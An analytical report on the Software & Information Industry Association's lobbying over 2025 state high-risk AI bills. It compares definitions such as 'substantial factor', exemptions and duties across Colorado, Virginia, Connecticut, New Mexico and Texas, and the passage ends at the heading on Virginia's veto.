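# The Software & Information Industry Association and the 2025 high-risk AI bills in Virginia and Texas

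## The association and the bills it faced

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) is a US trade association whose members sell software, data and published information. In early 2025 it lobbied state lawmakers over bills that would have put duties on businesses that build or use artificial intelligence for important decisions about people, such as whether to admit a student, hire an applicant or approve a mortgage. Virginia and Texas each considered one that year. Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, but the governor vetoed it on 24 March 2025. Texas lawmakers replaced HB 1709 with a narrower bill, HB 149, which became law on 22 June. Both Texas bills are called the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA.

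These bills were modeled on a law that Colorado passed in 2024. Much of the later argument was about the wording of that law's definitions.

### Who SIIA represents

SIIA reported "nearly 400 members" at the front of its *2025 Policy Priorities* (2025) and over 400 at the back. Its state policy manager, Abigail Wilson, repeated the lower figure that February in *Concerns about HB1089, Building Information Guardrails Data Act of 2025* (2025), a letter opposing a proposed Maryland tax on data brokers. Members include software and platform companies, AI model developers, financial data firms, academic publishers and education technology companies. Some build AI and others mainly use it, so a bill that moves a duty from the maker of a system to its user may reduce one member's obligations while adding to another's.

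Paul Lekas runs SIIA's policy work and, according to his conference biography (ASU+GSV Summit, *Paul Lekas*), is its subject expert on AI. But Bethany Abbate, SIIA's manager for AI policy, spoke at the state hearing most relevant here. Her prepared remarks, *Testimony of Bethany Abbate* (27 January 2025), cover a shared model bill and Texas's HB 1709.

SIIA's first preference was for states not to regulate AI. In its priorities for 2025, it backed federal legislation to override "a patchwork of state-level AI regulations" and preferred voluntary frameworks to prescriptive rules. It named the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. A bank might use this framework to decide who checks a credit-scoring model, how often, and what to do when the model errs. SIIA therefore sought amendments from state lawmakers as a fallback for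 as long as Congress did not act.

SIIA has a particular stake in these bills because of its work in education. Its *Education Technology* page calls it "the key champion for the education technology industry", and it drew up principles for AI in schools with help from Pearson, McGraw Hill, Instructure, D2L and GoGuardian, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *Ed-Tech Industry Group Calls for Equity, Data Privacy Safeguards in AI*. Colorado's law and similar bills cover decisions about education. Software that recommends which pupils enter an advanced maths course could plausibly fall under them. A reading app that picks a child's next exercise probably would not, but a cautious school district or its supplier might not want to take the risk.

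SIIA has also lobbied against a different type of bill, aimed at the developers of the most capable AI models. In 2024 it joined other groups in urging California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto SB 1047, arguing that developers could not foresee every misuse of a model and that safety rules belonged at the federal level. Newsom vetoed the bill. In July 2025 SIIA asked for a veto of New York's RAISE Act, but Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the act as enacted.

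### How a system came to count as high-risk

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's act on 17 May 2024, after the House passed it 41 to 22, according to the legislature's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It never took effect in that form, but its structure spread to other states.

The main category in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was the high-risk AI system, defined as one that, once in use, made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it had a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a person got education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms. A landlord's decision to refuse a tenant is one example.

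"Substantial factor" is the harder term, since it settles how much an AI output must weigh in a decision before the law applies. Colorado set three conditions:

- the output helps in making the decision;
- it is capable of altering the outcome;
- an AI system generated it.

Suppose a private college in Denver buys software that scores applicants from 1 to 100, and an admissions officer reads the score alongside the essays. Although the officer makes the decision, the software is high-risk under the law because the score helps and could change the result in a close case, even if it has never done so. Companies understandably wanted a tighter test, but lawmakers might also have good reason to resist one. If a human signature were enough for an exemption, a college could have someone approve every score without looking at it.

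The act's high-risk category excluded systems intended for a "narrow procedural task", such as putting applications in date order. It also excluded many everyday tools, including calculators, spreadsheets and spam filters, but only while they did not make a consequential decision or substantially influence one. Chatbots that answer questions were exempt on the same condition, as long as a use policy also barred discriminatory or harmful content.

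The act addressed algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people on grounds such as age, race, sex, religion or disability. "Treatment" would cover software that marks applicants down for their religion. "Impact" includes what lawyers call disparate impact, a worse outcome for a protected group that requires no proof of intent. If the college's software rewards unpaid internships and disabled applicants have had fewer of them, their scores will be lower even though nobody meant to exclude them. The word "unlawful" seems to mean that other discrimination law determines which of these outcomes count. Colorado exempted a company's own testing for bias and the use of AI solely to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity.

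### What developers and deployers had to do

Colorado divided the duties between developers, who build or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers, who use high-risk ones. In the example, the software company is the developer and the college is the deployer. Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.

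The developer's duties were mostly about disclosure. It had to give the college a summary of the training data, the system's known limits, a description of how it had tested for discrimination, and instructions for use and monitoring. It also had to publish a statement about its high-risk systems. If it learned that a system had caused discrimination, or probably had, it had 90 days to tell the state attorney general and every deployer it knew of. The act let developers keep trade secrets out of these documents, although the attorney general could demand the documentation given to deployers.

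Deployers had heavier duties. The college needed a risk management programme and an impact assessment, which is a written review of a system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. The assessment of the scoring software would record what the score is for, which applicant data it uses, whether the results might disfavour a protected group, and how staff monitor the system after launch. The college had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification.

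The college would have had to tell applicants about the software before making its decision. Anyone it turned down could have learned the main reasons, corrected wrong personal data and appealed, with human review where technically feasible. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time staff could have skipped the risk programme, the impact assessment and a public website statement if they did not train the system on their own data and met some further conditions. They would still have had to give applicants the notices and the chance to appeal.

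Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and individuals could not sue under it. A business that met its listed duties was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut this with evidence. A business also had a defence if it found and fixed a violation itself and otherwise followed the NIST framework together with an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, or a recognised equivalent. The parent law therefore already included the guidance SIIA favoured, but Colorado used the framework to measure compliance with binding duties, while SIIA wanted voluntary frameworks to replace prescriptive rules.

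Some later bills added to this scheme a distributor, who passes a system on to others, as a software reseller does, or an integrator, who builds it into another product. A firm that puts the scoring model inside a student-records package would be an integrator. The Texas bills also provided for a regulatory sandbox, a programme that lets a company test an AI system for a limited time without following certain state rules. A lender could use one to try out a new credit model on a small group of customers.

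### What became of Colorado's act

Polis had signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before its February 2026 start date. In 2025 they failed to agree on changes and only postponed the start to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the act in federal court, and the court halted enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. Polis signed a replacement in May.

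The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027. It covers AI outputs that "materially influence" a consequential decision, which means that the output must be more than a trivial factor and actually affect the outcome, whereas previously it only had to be capable of doing so. According to a comparison in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the new law drops the impact assessments and risk management programmes. It still requires notices, correction of wrong data and human review, but human review only where commercially reasonable. It also excludes "classroom personalization" and routine academic administration that does not materially influence a consequential decision. These exclusions benefit SIIA's education members, regardless of who requested them.

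The details were still undecided in late 2026, and the attorney general's office held a hearing on draft rules on 26 October. Crenshaw wrote in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) that the US Chamber of Commerce wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The January date had not changed when Zweifel-Keegan (2026) published *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* on 20 November. The lawsuit could still delay enforcement because the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI 28 days from the adoption of final rules to seek an injunction, whether those rules implement the old act or its successor.

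### The Multistate Working Group and its model bill

Other states took up Colorado's approach before any of that happened. In 2025 lawmakers in over a dozen states introduced such bills, according to Inside Privacy's *State Legislatures Consider New Wave of 2025 AI Legislation*. Many of these legislators already knew one another through the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. In *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, an open letter published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, they said they had been working together since 2022 and promised draft model bills by the beginning of January 2025.

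The Future of Privacy Forum, the think tank that convened the group, reported in *FPF no longer coordinates the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* (2024) that the group had more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states by October 2024. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, helped write the model bill and chaired the steering committee, which chose the group's topics and agenda. The hearing notice, Future of Privacy Forum's *Public Feedback Sessions for Multi-State AI Policy Working Group*, traces the "High-Risk AI" framework to legislation by Maroney and Robert Rodriguez, the senator who sponsored Colorado's act. The model bill was thus closely related to Colorado's law and shared a drafter with it.

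Michelle Maldonado, the Virginia delegate who sponsored HB 2094, sat on the steering committee and signed the open letter, along with four other Virginia legislators. Her bill also used Colorado's concept of a high-risk system, as MultiState noted in *AI Policy Defined*. These links make the bill's resemblance to the model bill unsurprising, but they do not show that she copied it. According to the open letter, a model bill by some members did not imply endorsement by the rest.

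In Texas the tie was loose. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, the author of HB 1709, belonged to the same steering committee but worked on his bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. Jules Polonetsky, the head of the Future of Privacy Forum, pointed this out on 25 February 2025 while answering critics of state AI legislation who had attacked his organisation. He denied that the Forum had played any part in the Texas bill, and in the same statement withdrew the Forum from the working group.

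The group had by then held its public hearing, on 27 January. Its members wanted comments on the model bill and HB 1709 together. The Consumer Federation of America, in *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* (2025), also counted a separate Connecticut bill, and Abbate treated the Connecticut version as a variation with its own additions. Each witness had five minutes to speak and up to ten for questions. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were on the programme, as were the trade union federation AFL-CIO and several consumer groups. Abbate was scheduled fourth that morning.

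## What SIIA asked of the shared model bill

Abbate told the working group that the model bill was "a thoughtful approach to address high-risk AI". She then asked its members to narrow several definitions, move some duties to different companies and, in Connecticut's case, delete a section. Connecticut's version, Maroney's own SB 2, added rules on technical documents and AI-generated content. Abbate seldom proposed exact wording, so her requests are easiest to follow alongside the full text of a bill. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the version a committee sent to the state senate that April, is later than the draft she had but keeps most of the features she objected to.

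### Four principles

Abbate wanted legislators to encourage innovation by regulating only high-risk uses and keeping the rules flexible. Until Congress acted, she wanted states to follow existing guidance such as the NIST framework and to define terms like "developer" and "deployer" the same way. She also wanted them to aim their rules at people who misuse AI and to take care with education.

The request for common terms has a practical basis, because a company that is a developer in one state and an integrator in another has to work out two sets of duties for the same product. Connecticut's April text did add an integrator, but the role had a purpose. The integrator had to sign a contract with the developer settling which of them would prepare the developer's documents.

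But alignment between state laws is also an argument against some of SIIA's other requests. Colorado had already enacted its definitions, so a state that narrowed them would have made state laws less consistent. Consumer Reports (2025), a nonprofit that tests products and lobbies for consumers, told Connecticut legislators to adopt Colorado's wording of "substantial factor" partly so that the two laws would match.

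The principle about misuse has a different weakness, since software can discriminate without anyone intending it. Consumer Reports cited a program that many hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its makers wanted to find the patients who would become sickest, but it predicted who would spend the most on care, and independent researchers found it biased against Black patients. A law aimed at deliberate harm would not have covered it. Abbate asked only for "some focus" on intentional misuse, so she was not proposing to drop the rest of the bill.

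### What would count as discrimination

Abbate wanted "algorithmic discrimination" to cover only "measurable, demonstrable harm". She gave no example of the "ambiguous or subjective criteria" she hoped to exclude, and Connecticut's definition already covered only unlawful treatment or impact. She also recommended focusing on "legal or similarly significant effects", which would have changed little because Connecticut's definition of a consequential decision used nearly the same words.

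The harm requirement could have mattered more. Suppose a college tests its admissions software and finds that it scores disabled applicants lower, but nobody has lost a place yet. Under Connecticut's text, the college would know of a risk and would have to take reasonable care to protect applicants from it. If discrimination began only when someone could measure and demonstrate harm, the college might argue that it had nothing to prevent. But a developer could fairly say that it cannot test a product against a standard that each reader interprets differently.

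Consumer groups replied that people cannot demonstrate harm from a system they have never heard of. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) told the Connecticut committee that residents had no way to know whether companies were using AI in decisions about their jobs, housing or education. Consumer Reports added that without notice, both the public and enforcers struggle to find evidence for a claim, even under existing civil rights law. This is a good reason to keep the notices and impact assessments, whatever the definition of harm. SIIA wanted deployers to give the notices, but it did not ask to abolish them.

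Connecticut's April text required developers and deployers to report discrimination to the attorney general only when it affected at least 1,000 consumers, so a college that unlawfully rejected 900 applicants would not have had to report itself. EPIC asked the committee to remove the threshold. David Deroches of the Connecticut Council on Freedom of Information warned that developers could exploit it to keep discriminating indefinitely, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), which summarises the testimony on SB 2.

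Consumer Reports also wanted the law to focus on actual discrimination, but its proposal would have made the law stricter. It asked to replace the duty of reasonable care with a ban on discriminatory systems, objecting that a company could gain the presumption of care through paperwork even if its system had discriminated.

### When a tool is merely "assisting"

Abbate asked for a narrower definition of "substantial factor" but proposed no wording. Three days later her colleague Abigail Wilson offered an example in a letter about New Mexico's HB 60. Wilson (2025) called that bill's definition "very broad" and quoted Virginia's HB 2094, which required the AI output to be the "principal basis" for a decision. The table shows how four versions of the test apply to an admissions officer who reads a software score alongside the essays. The New Mexico wording comes from the New Mexico Legislature's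 *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

| Text | What the AI output must do | Is the admissions score covered? |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico HB 60, as introduced | Help in the decision and be capable of altering, advising or influencing it; or serve as a partial basis or recommendation | Yes |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Help in the decision and be capable of altering the outcome | Yes |
| Connecticut SB 2, April 2025 | Alter the outcome, or serve as a basis for the decision, with an exception for some human involvement | Unclear |
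| Virginia HB 2094, as Wilson quoted it | Be the principal basis and be capable of altering the outcome | Probably not |

Under the Virginia wording, the college could say that the score only assists the officer, whose principal basis is the whole file. It would then owe applicants no notice. Consumer groups thought many companies would make the same argument. EPIC warned that a company could have an employee rubber-stamp each recommendation, even if the employee had no power to depart from it. Writing about the Virginia bill, Consumer Reports (2025) also warned that a company that decides it is exempt stops disclosing, so an enforcer is unlikely to discover that the company was wrong.

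The consumer groups' best evidence came from New York City, where a law on hiring software covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Employers that use these tools must publish a yearly bias audit and notify applicants. Researchers from Cornell University, the research institute Data & Society and Consumer Reports itself looked at 391 employers, and fewer than 20 had posted the audit reports or notices, according to EPIC. The researchers partly blamed definitions that let employers decide whether the law applied to them. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, so the figure does not show that they broke the law. But outsiders could not tell which ones had used them, which is the problem the consumer groups were describing.

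Connecticut's test, that the output "alters the outcome", is hard to apply because someone has to prove what the officer would have decided without the score. Consumer Reports doubted that even the officer could say, let alone the attorney general, and EPIC cited research finding that people underestimate how much automated advice sways them. Colorado's test is easier to apply because it requires only that the score could change a result, which an investigator could establish from the college's instructions to its staff.

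"Principal basis" seems a poor way to separate risky tools from harmless ones, because a score that counts for a third of a decision can still determine who gets in. Even so, there is a reasonable case for narrower wording. AdvaMed, a trade group for medical device makers, told the Connecticut committee that a decision made by software alone carries a different level of risk from one made by a person with software's help. Broad wording requires the same paperwork for both. Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum also thought SB 2 had grown too broad and would be one of the most extensive AI laws in the country.

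The argument also covered the list of exempt systems. EPIC and Consumer Reports wanted to delete the exemption for a "narrow procedural task" because they feared companies would apply it to résumé screening. The April text replaced the phrase with examples such as sorting incoming documents and spotting duplicate applications. It also denied the exemption to any system that was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. That looks like a sensible fix, although whether a system is exempt again depends on what "substantial factor" means.

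### Tutoring programs and admissions tools

Abbate spent the most time on education. She feared that cautious schools would avoid useful software for personalised learning, teacher support and administration, even where the bill's exceptions might protect them. At a minimum, she wanted the definition of a consequential decision to name specific areas of concern rather than give an open-ended list.

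Connecticut's April text covered decisions on access to education or vocational training, "including, but not limited to", those on admissions, financial aid and scholarships. An admissions-screening tool plainly falls within that. A maths tutoring program that gives a pupil more fractions after three wrong answers probably does not, because the choice of an exercise has no significant effect on access to education. But if a private school later uses the program's scores to help decide which pupils may take algebra, the phrase "but not limited to" might bring that use within the text.

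If the school treated the program as high-risk, it would take on a deployer's duties, including conducting a yearly impact assessment and explaining its reasons to each pupil it kept out of algebra. Those duties make sense for the algebra decision but very little sense for the hundreds of exercises the program chooses each week, and a small school might well cancel its subscription to be safe.

A closed list would remove the doubt, but it would also exclude anything legislators hadn't thought of. A list limited to admissions, aid and scholarships, for example, would miss software that flags a student for cheating in an online exam and leads to an expulsion. It might be better to state in the bill that choosing lessons and exercises is not a consequential decision. Abbate praised Texas's bill as more limited because it referred to "education enrollment or an education opportunity", but that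 wording also leaves doubt, since a place in an algebra class is surely an opportunity.

Her request was still mild for the education sector. The Connecticut Conference of Independent Colleges asked the committee to exempt all of higher education, an exemption that would have covered the admissions tool as well as the tutoring tool.

### Who informs applicants and who sees the documents

SIIA wanted deployers, not developers, to make the disclosures to consumers. Abbate argued that developers often do not know how a customer will use their product. The argument is strong for notices about decisions, because a software company cannot easily notify applicants whose names it never sees. Connecticut's April text already made deployers responsible for those notices.

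The request would have made more difference to chatbots. Connecticut required anyone offering a system meant to interact with consumers to ensure that consumers knew it was AI, unless this was obvious. New Mexico's bill explicitly put the same duty on the developer. If a college puts a vendor's chatbot on its admissions page, the college controls the page and can label the chatbot as AI. Under SIIA's approach, only the college would be responsible for doing so.

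Connecticut's text required the college to tell a rejected applicant how and to what extent the software had contributed to the decision. To do so, the college would need documents from the developer. Abbate wanted limits on what developers had to share. She was concerned about requirements to give technical documentation to third parties and the attorney general, and she wanted developers to keep their trade secrets. She suggested relying on industry practices such as model cards, which are short summaries of what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails.

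By April the Connecticut text met part of this request. Developers could supply the information through similar summaries and did not have to give deployers trade secrets. The attorney general could demand a developer's documents only when investigating a suspected violation, and the developer could mark confidential material to keep it from public release. Abbate had wanted a limit on the attorney general's demands but did not say what it should be. Consumer Reports, objecting to a similar restriction in Virginia, argued that the attorney general's office does not compete with the companies it investigates. In both states the office would also be the only enforcer, so if it could not obtain a document, nobody could use that document to prove a violation. The argument for access seems stronger, provided that the office keeps the documents confidential.

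### Labels on AI-generated content

Abbate asked Connecticut to delete its section on synthetic content, meaning images, audio, video or text that AI has produced or altered. The section required developers to ensure that people could recognise such content as synthetic by the time anyone other than its creator first saw or heard it. It exempted material that consisted only of text, informed the public on a matter of public interest or was unlikely to mislead a reasonable person.

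She argued that developers cannot control what happens to content after it leaves their systems, and that they would struggle to tell which items were exempt. The bill's text partly supports her argument. The developer of an image generator cannot know whether a picture of a flooded street will illustrate a news article or a hoax, although the exceptions may depend on that. A user can also crop out a visible label. The bill required the labelling technology to work well only "as far as technically feasible", but did not apply that condition to the basic duty to mark the content.

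Only the developer can mark every image when it is created, and a person who means to deceive is very unlikely to add a label voluntarily. Legislators could have required developers to add the mark without holding them responsible for later tampering. Abbate preferred to remove the section and wait for the industry's own methods to improve.

The Connecticut senate removed much more than she had asked for. Its May amendment took out the synthetic content section and the duties of developers, integrators and deployers, according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2025). The rest of the bill died on 4 June, as BillTrack50's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records. This evidence does not show that SIIA caused either outcome, because hospitals, other trade groups and the state's own economic development commissioner had also objected to the bill or its regulatory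 sections.

### The New Mexico letter

Wilson's letter on HB 60, dated 30 January 2025, repeated the principles of Abbate's testimony more bluntly. Abbate had wanted "some focus" on intentional harm, while Wilson said that AI legislation should protect consumers "by focusing on" those who misuse AI tools to cause it. She objected specifically to the definitions of "high-risk" and "substantial factor".

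Wilson complained that HB 60 lacked exemptions for "sufficient human review" and for a "preparatory task", both of which she said came from the European Union's AI Act. The bill as introduced had no exemption for preparatory tasks, but it did use the words "sufficient human review" in an exemption for software that looks for patterns in past decisions. Wilson may have wanted a general exemption for any decision that a person reviews. If so, her request is in some tension with Abbate's warning, three days earlier, that a "human oversight" exemption in Texas could create loopholes.

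SIIA made no request about education in the letter, perhaps because New Mexico's HB 60 used almost the same phrase that Abbate had praised in Texas's bill. The letter also did not mention the bill's protection of trade secrets or the state justice department's power to demand documents. The department could use that power without suspecting a violation, which made it wider than the power in Connecticut's April text. SIIA may not have been content with these parts, since Wilson wrote that it had "remaining concerns" and offered to discuss them.

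Wilson did not ask the committee to reject the bill, and her letter did not mention lawsuits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote to the same committee on the same day and urged it not to pass HB 60 as drafted, objecting above all to a provision that let individuals sue.

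## Virginia's HB 2094, passed and vetoed

SIIA does not appear to have taken a public position on HB 2094. Abbate did not mention Virginia's bill in her testimony, and SIIA is not among the groups in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for* HB 2094. The Business Software Alliance did comment, but it is a separate trade group. SIIA came closest to a view in Wilson's letter to New Mexico, where she cited one of HB 2094's definitions as a narrower alternative. Her approval of that definition does not amount to supporting the bill or asking the governor to veto it.

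SIIA did lobby on other Virginia bills that session. On 14 January 2025, SIIA (2025) wrote to a state senate committee about SB 769, which would have amended Virginia's consumer privacy law, because it feared that the proposed rules on consent to cookies would tire and confuse people. That month it also joined a coalition against HB 2462, a bill on digital replicas of people. The coalition argued that the bill conflicted with federal copyright law, put undue liability on online services and infringed free speech. Perhaps SIIA left HB 2094 alone because the text already suited its members fairly well, or because other trade groups were already lobbying on it.

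### Which systems the bill covered

The version of HB 2094 that reached the governor, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), defined a high-risk system as one "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a substantial factor in making one. This made intended purpose the test, whereas Colorado had classified systems by what they did once in use.

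If a landlord pasted rental applications into a general-purpose chatbot and asked it to rank them, the chatbot's developer would have had no duties under the Virginia bill, because nobody built the chatbot to choose tenants. That seems fair, since a developer can hardly document a use it never planned. But the landlord might also have had none, because the bill did not make clear whose intention counted. That seems harder to justify, since she knows what she is using the chatbot for.

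A substantial factor had to be the "principal basis" for the decision. The bill defined "principal basis" as using an AI output without human review, oversight, involvement or intervention, "or" without meaningful consideration by a human. On one reading of that "or", any human involvement would take a system outside the law, even the rubber-stamping that consumer groups feared. On a stricter reading, the law would still apply to rubber-stamping, because it is not meaningful consideration. The attorney general would have had a decent argument for the stricter reading, because the bill required courts to interpret consumers' protections broadly and exemptions narrowly.

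The bill covered decisions to provide or deny the following:

- parole, probation and other release from custody or court supervision;
- education enrolment or an education opportunity;
- access to employment;
- financial or lending services;
- access to health care;
- housing;
- insurance;
- marital status;
- legal services.

The bill's duties fell on "persons", a term that excluded governments and their political subdivisions. Parole boards are government bodies, so the parole entry on this list would have applied to almost nobody, except perhaps private contractors.

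The same exclusion matters for SIIA's education members. Abbate had worried that cautious schools would give up useful software, but public school districts would have had no deployer duties in Virginia. A private school using a high-risk system would have had them. The position of a supplier to public schools is less certain, because a pupil using the software might have counted as a consumer.

### The exemptions

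Virginia's list of exempt technologies had 19 entries, including databases, spreadsheets and chatbots with an acceptable use policy. Unlike Colorado's exemptions, these applied even if the tool made a consequential decision.

The bill also excluded systems intended to perform a "preparatory task" for an assessment. Software that cuts 500 résumés to 20 before a manager starts interviewing is arguably preparatory, even though it decides the outcome for the other 480 applicants.

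Regulated industries had their own exemptions. The bill did not apply to insurers already subject to state rules on unfair discrimination, or to hospitals using AI recommendations that a clinician had to act on. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025), the version that Maldonado introduced in January, exempted a bank only if its regulator imposed requirements at least as strict as the bill's, including regular audits for discrimination. The final text dropped that condition and exempted any bank or mortgage lender subject to published guidance on high-risk AI. The sentence containing this exemption breaks off at "and such guidance or regulations", possibly because of an incomplete deletion.

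Another clause protected a company's ability to provide a product "specifically requested by a consumer". A landlord could have argued that everyone who applies for a flat has requested one. The argument would probably have failed, because the bill required companies to prove that they qualified for an exemption and courts to read exemptions narrowly.

### Duties and penalties

As in Colorado, developers and deployers would both have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but a developer's duty would have covered only "intended and contracted uses". Developers would have had to give deployers much the same documents as under Colorado's act, but would not have had to publish a statement about their systems or report discrimination to the attorney general.

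HB 2094 required a deployer to have a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment before first using a system, and to complete a new assessment before using a significantly updated version. Colorado's law also required an assessment every year. Under HB 2094, the deployer had to tell people about the system, including which personal characteristics it measured and how, before or when it used the system to interact with them.

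The bill's rights to an explanation, a correction and an appeal would have been narrower than Colorado's. They would have applied only when an adverse decision used personal data beyond what the person had supplied directly. For example, a tenant would have had a right to an explanation if she was rejected because of a purchased credit report, but not if the decision was based only on her own application form.

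Unlike Colorado's act, the bill had no exemption for small companies. The introduced text's standard for a risk programme took into account the deployer's size and the cost of running the programme. The final text dropped that wording and mentioned size only as a factor for the attorney general to consider when deciding whether to let a company fix a violation.

The law would have taken effect on 1 July 2026, and only the attorney general could have enforced it. The office had to consult the company about whether it could fix a violation, and could then allow 45 days to do so. A company that found a problem itself had a defence if it fixed the problem within 45 days, reported it and otherwise complied. Penalties were up to $1,000 per violation, or $1,000 to $10,000 if the violation was wilful, plus legal costs. The bill did not define what counted as a single violation, so unlawfully rejecting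 900 applicants might have brought one penalty or 900. According to the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget, the attorney general's office expected to need three more staff, at $425,475 a year.

### How the text compares with SIIA's requests

The introduced bill dates from 7 January 2025, almost three weeks before Abbate testified. It met several of the requests she later made about the model bill and Connecticut's version.

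| What SIIA wanted in such bills | HB 2094 as introduced | HB 2094 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on legal or similarly significant effects | Yes, including effects on cost or terms | Yes, without cost or terms |
| A narrower "substantial factor" | Yes, "principal basis" | Yes, "principal basis" |
| Discrimination limited to measurable, demonstrable harm | No | No |
| A limited education category | "Education enrollment or an education opportunity" | Same wording |
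| Common roles across states | Adds distributor and integrator | Developer and deployer only |
| Protection for trade secrets | Yes | Yes, and for other legally protected confidential information |
| No labelling rule for synthetic content | Labels required | Labels required, but only from high-risk generative systems |

The education wording is the phrase that Abbate praised in Texas's bill.

Removing "cost or terms" went beyond her request for a significant effect. The introduced bill could have applied to a lender whose software approved older borrowers but charged them more. The final bill probably would not have, because the lender had not denied anyone a loan.

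Legislators removed the extra roles, distributor and integrator, in stages. The introduced bill required a distributor to withdraw a system immediately if it had reason to think the system broke the rules, a heavy demand on a reseller that did not build the system. On 27 January, the day Abbate spoke, the General Assembly printed a House committee version that dropped distributors but kept integrators. The draft that a committee offered in the state senate on 12 February had neither.

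This simplified the bill but left a gap. Suppose a firm builds an admissions-scoring model into a student-records package without substantially changing the model. Under the House committee's version, the firm had to pass the model developer's documents to the college. Under the final bill, the firm was neither a developer nor a deployer, so it had no duties to the college. The model's developer had to supply documents only to deployers and other developers. The college would still have needed that information for its impact assessment.

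SIIA's members would have gained from the trade secret provisions. A company could redact trade secrets even from documents the attorney general demanded, as long as it declared the redactions. The final bill also required a company that withheld information to notify the person entitled to it and explain why. Abbate had wanted limits on the attorney general's demands, and Virginia's bill confined most demands to documents relevant to an investigation.

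The House committee's version included two requirements that would have displeased industry. It allowed a deployer to claim the presumption of reasonable care only after an independent audit by a firm on the attorney general's list, and it required a public web page explaining how the system worked. The House rejected that version on 3 February and adopted one from its Appropriations Committee. Neither requirement is in the final bill.

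None of this shows that SIIA influenced the bill's text. Most of the wording SIIA would have liked was already in the bill before the hearing, and many other groups were lobbying on it. A supporter writing in Cardinal News (2025) said that legislators had drafted the bill with "thorough industry input", but did not credit any particular association.

### A narrow passage, with critics on both sides

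The House passed the bill by 51 votes to 47 on 4 February, and the Senate passed its own version by 21 to 19 on 19 February. The House accepted the Senate's version the next day by 52 to 46, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025). Pluribus News reported that the bill passed along party lines and that Maldonado described her task as balancing "often diametrically opposed" perspectives.

Business groups mainly objected to the burden the bill would impose. On the day of the Senate vote, before the House had given its final approval, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Governor Glenn Youngkin to veto the bill. It argued that legislators should rely on existing laws first and that nobody had properly studied how the impact assessments would affect smaller businesses. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, also wrote to the governor to oppose the bill.

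The Electronic Transactions Association, which represents payment companies, told the House that "a financial or lending service" was too broad a category. It feared that the bill would cover AI that sorts expenses for tax purposes. That seems unlikely, because sorting expenses does not provide or deny anyone a financial service. The association had a stronger argument that lenders already faced federal rules on discrimination, and the final bill largely exempted lenders.

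Consumer Reports and other consumer groups, by contrast, found the bill too weak. On 16 February, EPIC (2025) and other privacy advocates sent senators a letter marked "oppose unless amended", saying that the bill fell far short of its goal. After the veto, EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) said that the bill's shortcomings would have made it "almost meaningless in practice".

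EPIC was right about the loopholes, but "almost meaningless" may go too far. Under the bill, a large private landlord whose software rejected applicants with no human involved would have had to assess the system for discrimination and tell applicants how it worked. The veto denied Virginians those protections, at least for now. EPIC's stronger argument was that other states might copy Virginia's definitions. IAPP's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* reported that EPIC law fellow Kara Williams warned other states not to repeat Virginia's mistakes.

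Not everyone who wanted regulation agreed with EPIC. The Transparency Coalition, a Seattle group, supported the bill because of its "strong protections against discrimination".

### The compliance estimate

Accounts of the veto give very different figures for the bill's cost. The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2025) wrote that compliance would have cost AI developers nearly $30 million, citing unnamed "industry analysts". Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry coalition Chamber of Progress, put the cost at $290 million in Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025). He cited his own organisation's analysis, which CIO Dive dated to February 2025.

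The smaller figure may be the larger one with a digit missing, since $29 million is "nearly $30 million". It could also come from a separate calculation or a different way of counting the same costs. Neither Ogletree Deakins nor Kovacevich explained how many companies would pay, how much each would spend or over what period, so it is impossible to tell which figure is more accurate.

The $290 million figure warrants caution. It equals about 17 per cent of the $1.71 billion at which Kovacevich valued Virginia's whole AI sector in the same article, though the comparison is rough because employers and landlords outside the sector would have paid some of the cost. He also wrote that each model update would trigger additional costs, but the bill required a new impact assessment only for a "significant" update. The final text had dropped the definition of a significant update, though, so a careful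 company might have paid for more assessments than it needed.

The supporter in Cardinal News called the industry's research "slapdash". Chamber of Progress had an interest in a high number, but that does not make the number wrong. The figure needed a published breakdown that legislators could check against the bill's text.

### The veto

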